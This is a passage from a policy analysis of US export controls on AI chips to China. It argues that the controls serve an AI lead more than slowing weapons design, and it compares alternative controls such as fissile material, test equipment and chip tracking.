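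Another argument for broad controls is that military and civilian buyers are hard to tell apart. Tang and Tran point out that Chinese owners can move chips after import and use shell companies to hide the real user. Of the 879,000 chips the United States approved, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies with military ties.

This is a good reason to think that weapons institutes would still get some chips under a ban that covered only sales to named institutes. A ban on sales to everyone might not keep chips from them either, because they could still use smuggled and domestic ones. Pottinger told the committee that H200 sales would improve China's capabilities in nuclear weapons, the first of about a dozen military uses he listed, but he did not explain how. His detailed evidence concerned AI companies and chip production.

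### A lead in AI as the real aim

Officials who worked on the controls describe a broader purpose. Jon Finer, Biden's principal deputy national security adviser, testified beside Pottinger. In *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026), he wrote that the chip controls aimed to maintain the American technological advantage, and that he believed they had succeeded. His statement does not mention nuclear weapons or hypersonic missiles. Cass, a witness at the same hearing, quoted the Trump administration's AI plan, which calls denying adversaries advanced computing a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". Castro disagrees with all of them about whether the policy works, but he too describes its goal as preserving the American lead in AI.

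A lead in AI also has military uses outside weapons design. Steinfeld (2025) quotes Sullivan as saying that export controls could "degrade their battlefield capabilities" over time. Armed forces that run AI in thousands of drones, sensors and command posts need many chips, so a general shortage could hurt them even if it hardly affected warhead designers. NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) reports that Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, believes billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China, and that some are at military AI research organisations.

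The choice of aim affects where the government should set its thresholds. If the aim is a lead in AI, the total number of chips that reach China matters most. Losing a few thousand to smugglers is tolerable, but selling a million H200s would be a serious setback. The limit on rented computing also has to allow for evasion. Tang and Tran report experts' advice that the limit might have to be ten times lower if a user could split a job among ten clusters. For the November 2026 rule, that would mean about 76 H100s instead of 758.

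A threshold meant to slow warhead design would have to work even for very small quantities of chips, and no government has managed this with chips that companies sell by the million. Slowing weapons design is therefore a weak reason for the controls as BIS has written them. Anyone who supports the controls mainly to preserve the AI lead would do better to defend them on that ground, because the government could then judge them by China's share of the world's computing.

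### Other points of control

Governments could try to slow weapons design in other ways. The table compares these with the chip controls; the entries are rough judgements.

| Point of control | Cost to trade and research | Effect on China's weapons design | Effect on a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High: billions of dollars in lost sales | Small, except for very large searches | Very small |
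| Chipmaking equipment and memory | High: tens of billions of dollars in yearly sales | Small, but longer lasting | Very small |
| Fissile material and enrichment equipment | Moderate: inspections of civilian nuclear plants | Very small: China makes its own | The largest of any control |
| Simulation software | Low if limited to specialised programs | Some for missiles, little for warheads | Some for missiles |
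| Wind tunnels and test equipment | Low: few buyers | Small: China has its own | Considerable for hypersonic missiles |
| Checks on end users | Moderate: paperwork, inspections and some loss of privacy | Small inside China | Moderate |
| Government tests of AI models | Low | Very small: China has its own models | Uncertain |

Controls on fissile material target a step that no new nuclear state can avoid. Outsiders use fissile material to estimate how much North Korea's arsenal could grow. SIPRI estimates that the country may have about 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more, according to DW. Enrichment plants are also much harder to hide than a few servers, so a government with a fixed budget for preventing new nuclear states would do better to spend it on inspectors and on licences for enrichment equipment than on tracking chips.

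Controls on specialised software and test equipment may work better for hypersonic missiles. Few companies make the kind of American engineering software that Chinese missile scientists have used, so controlling it would do little economic harm. But their institutes already share copies, so a ban would mainly deny them updates and technical support. Large wind tunnels and arcjets should be easier to control because there are few sales to monitor, as there were with Cray supercomputers in the 1980s. A ban on tunnels would delay a country starting a missile programme much more than it would delay China.

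Limits on chipmaking equipment have a broader effect. The think tank IFP argues that Huawei cannot make AI chips at scale mainly because of American and allied controls on manufacturing equipment, and that chip sales to China would hardly change this. These controls have large gaps too. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* reports a House committee's finding that American, Japanese and Dutch companies legally sold China $38 billion of this equipment in a year, partly because the three countries' rules differ. Closing the gaps would do more to preserve a lead in AI than to slow warhead design, because Chinese factories can already make the few thousand chips a weapons laboratory needs.

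Checks on end users fail most often after the first sale. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had got the company's chips into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after inspectors could not check some shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

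American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes several remedies that Congress is considering. The Chip Security Act would require better tracking of advanced chips. Nvidia already has software that can report which country some of its chips are in, and Sanders thinks location checks could reduce smuggling to negligible levels. But Tang and Tran say early versions are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to detect that a chip meant for Malaysia is in China, but not that a chip sold legally to a Chinese internet company has ended up in a weapons institute. The AI Overwatch Act would require the government to verify that buyers do not support military activities that threaten the United States. American officials have had little success with such checks inside China since the 1990s.

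Government testing of AI models costs less, since arrangements with several leading companies already exist. It could show whether a model gives a newcomer real help, which the developer could then block before release. However, the tests cover only companies that cooperate, and a newcomer who gets no help from an American model can download a Chinese one.
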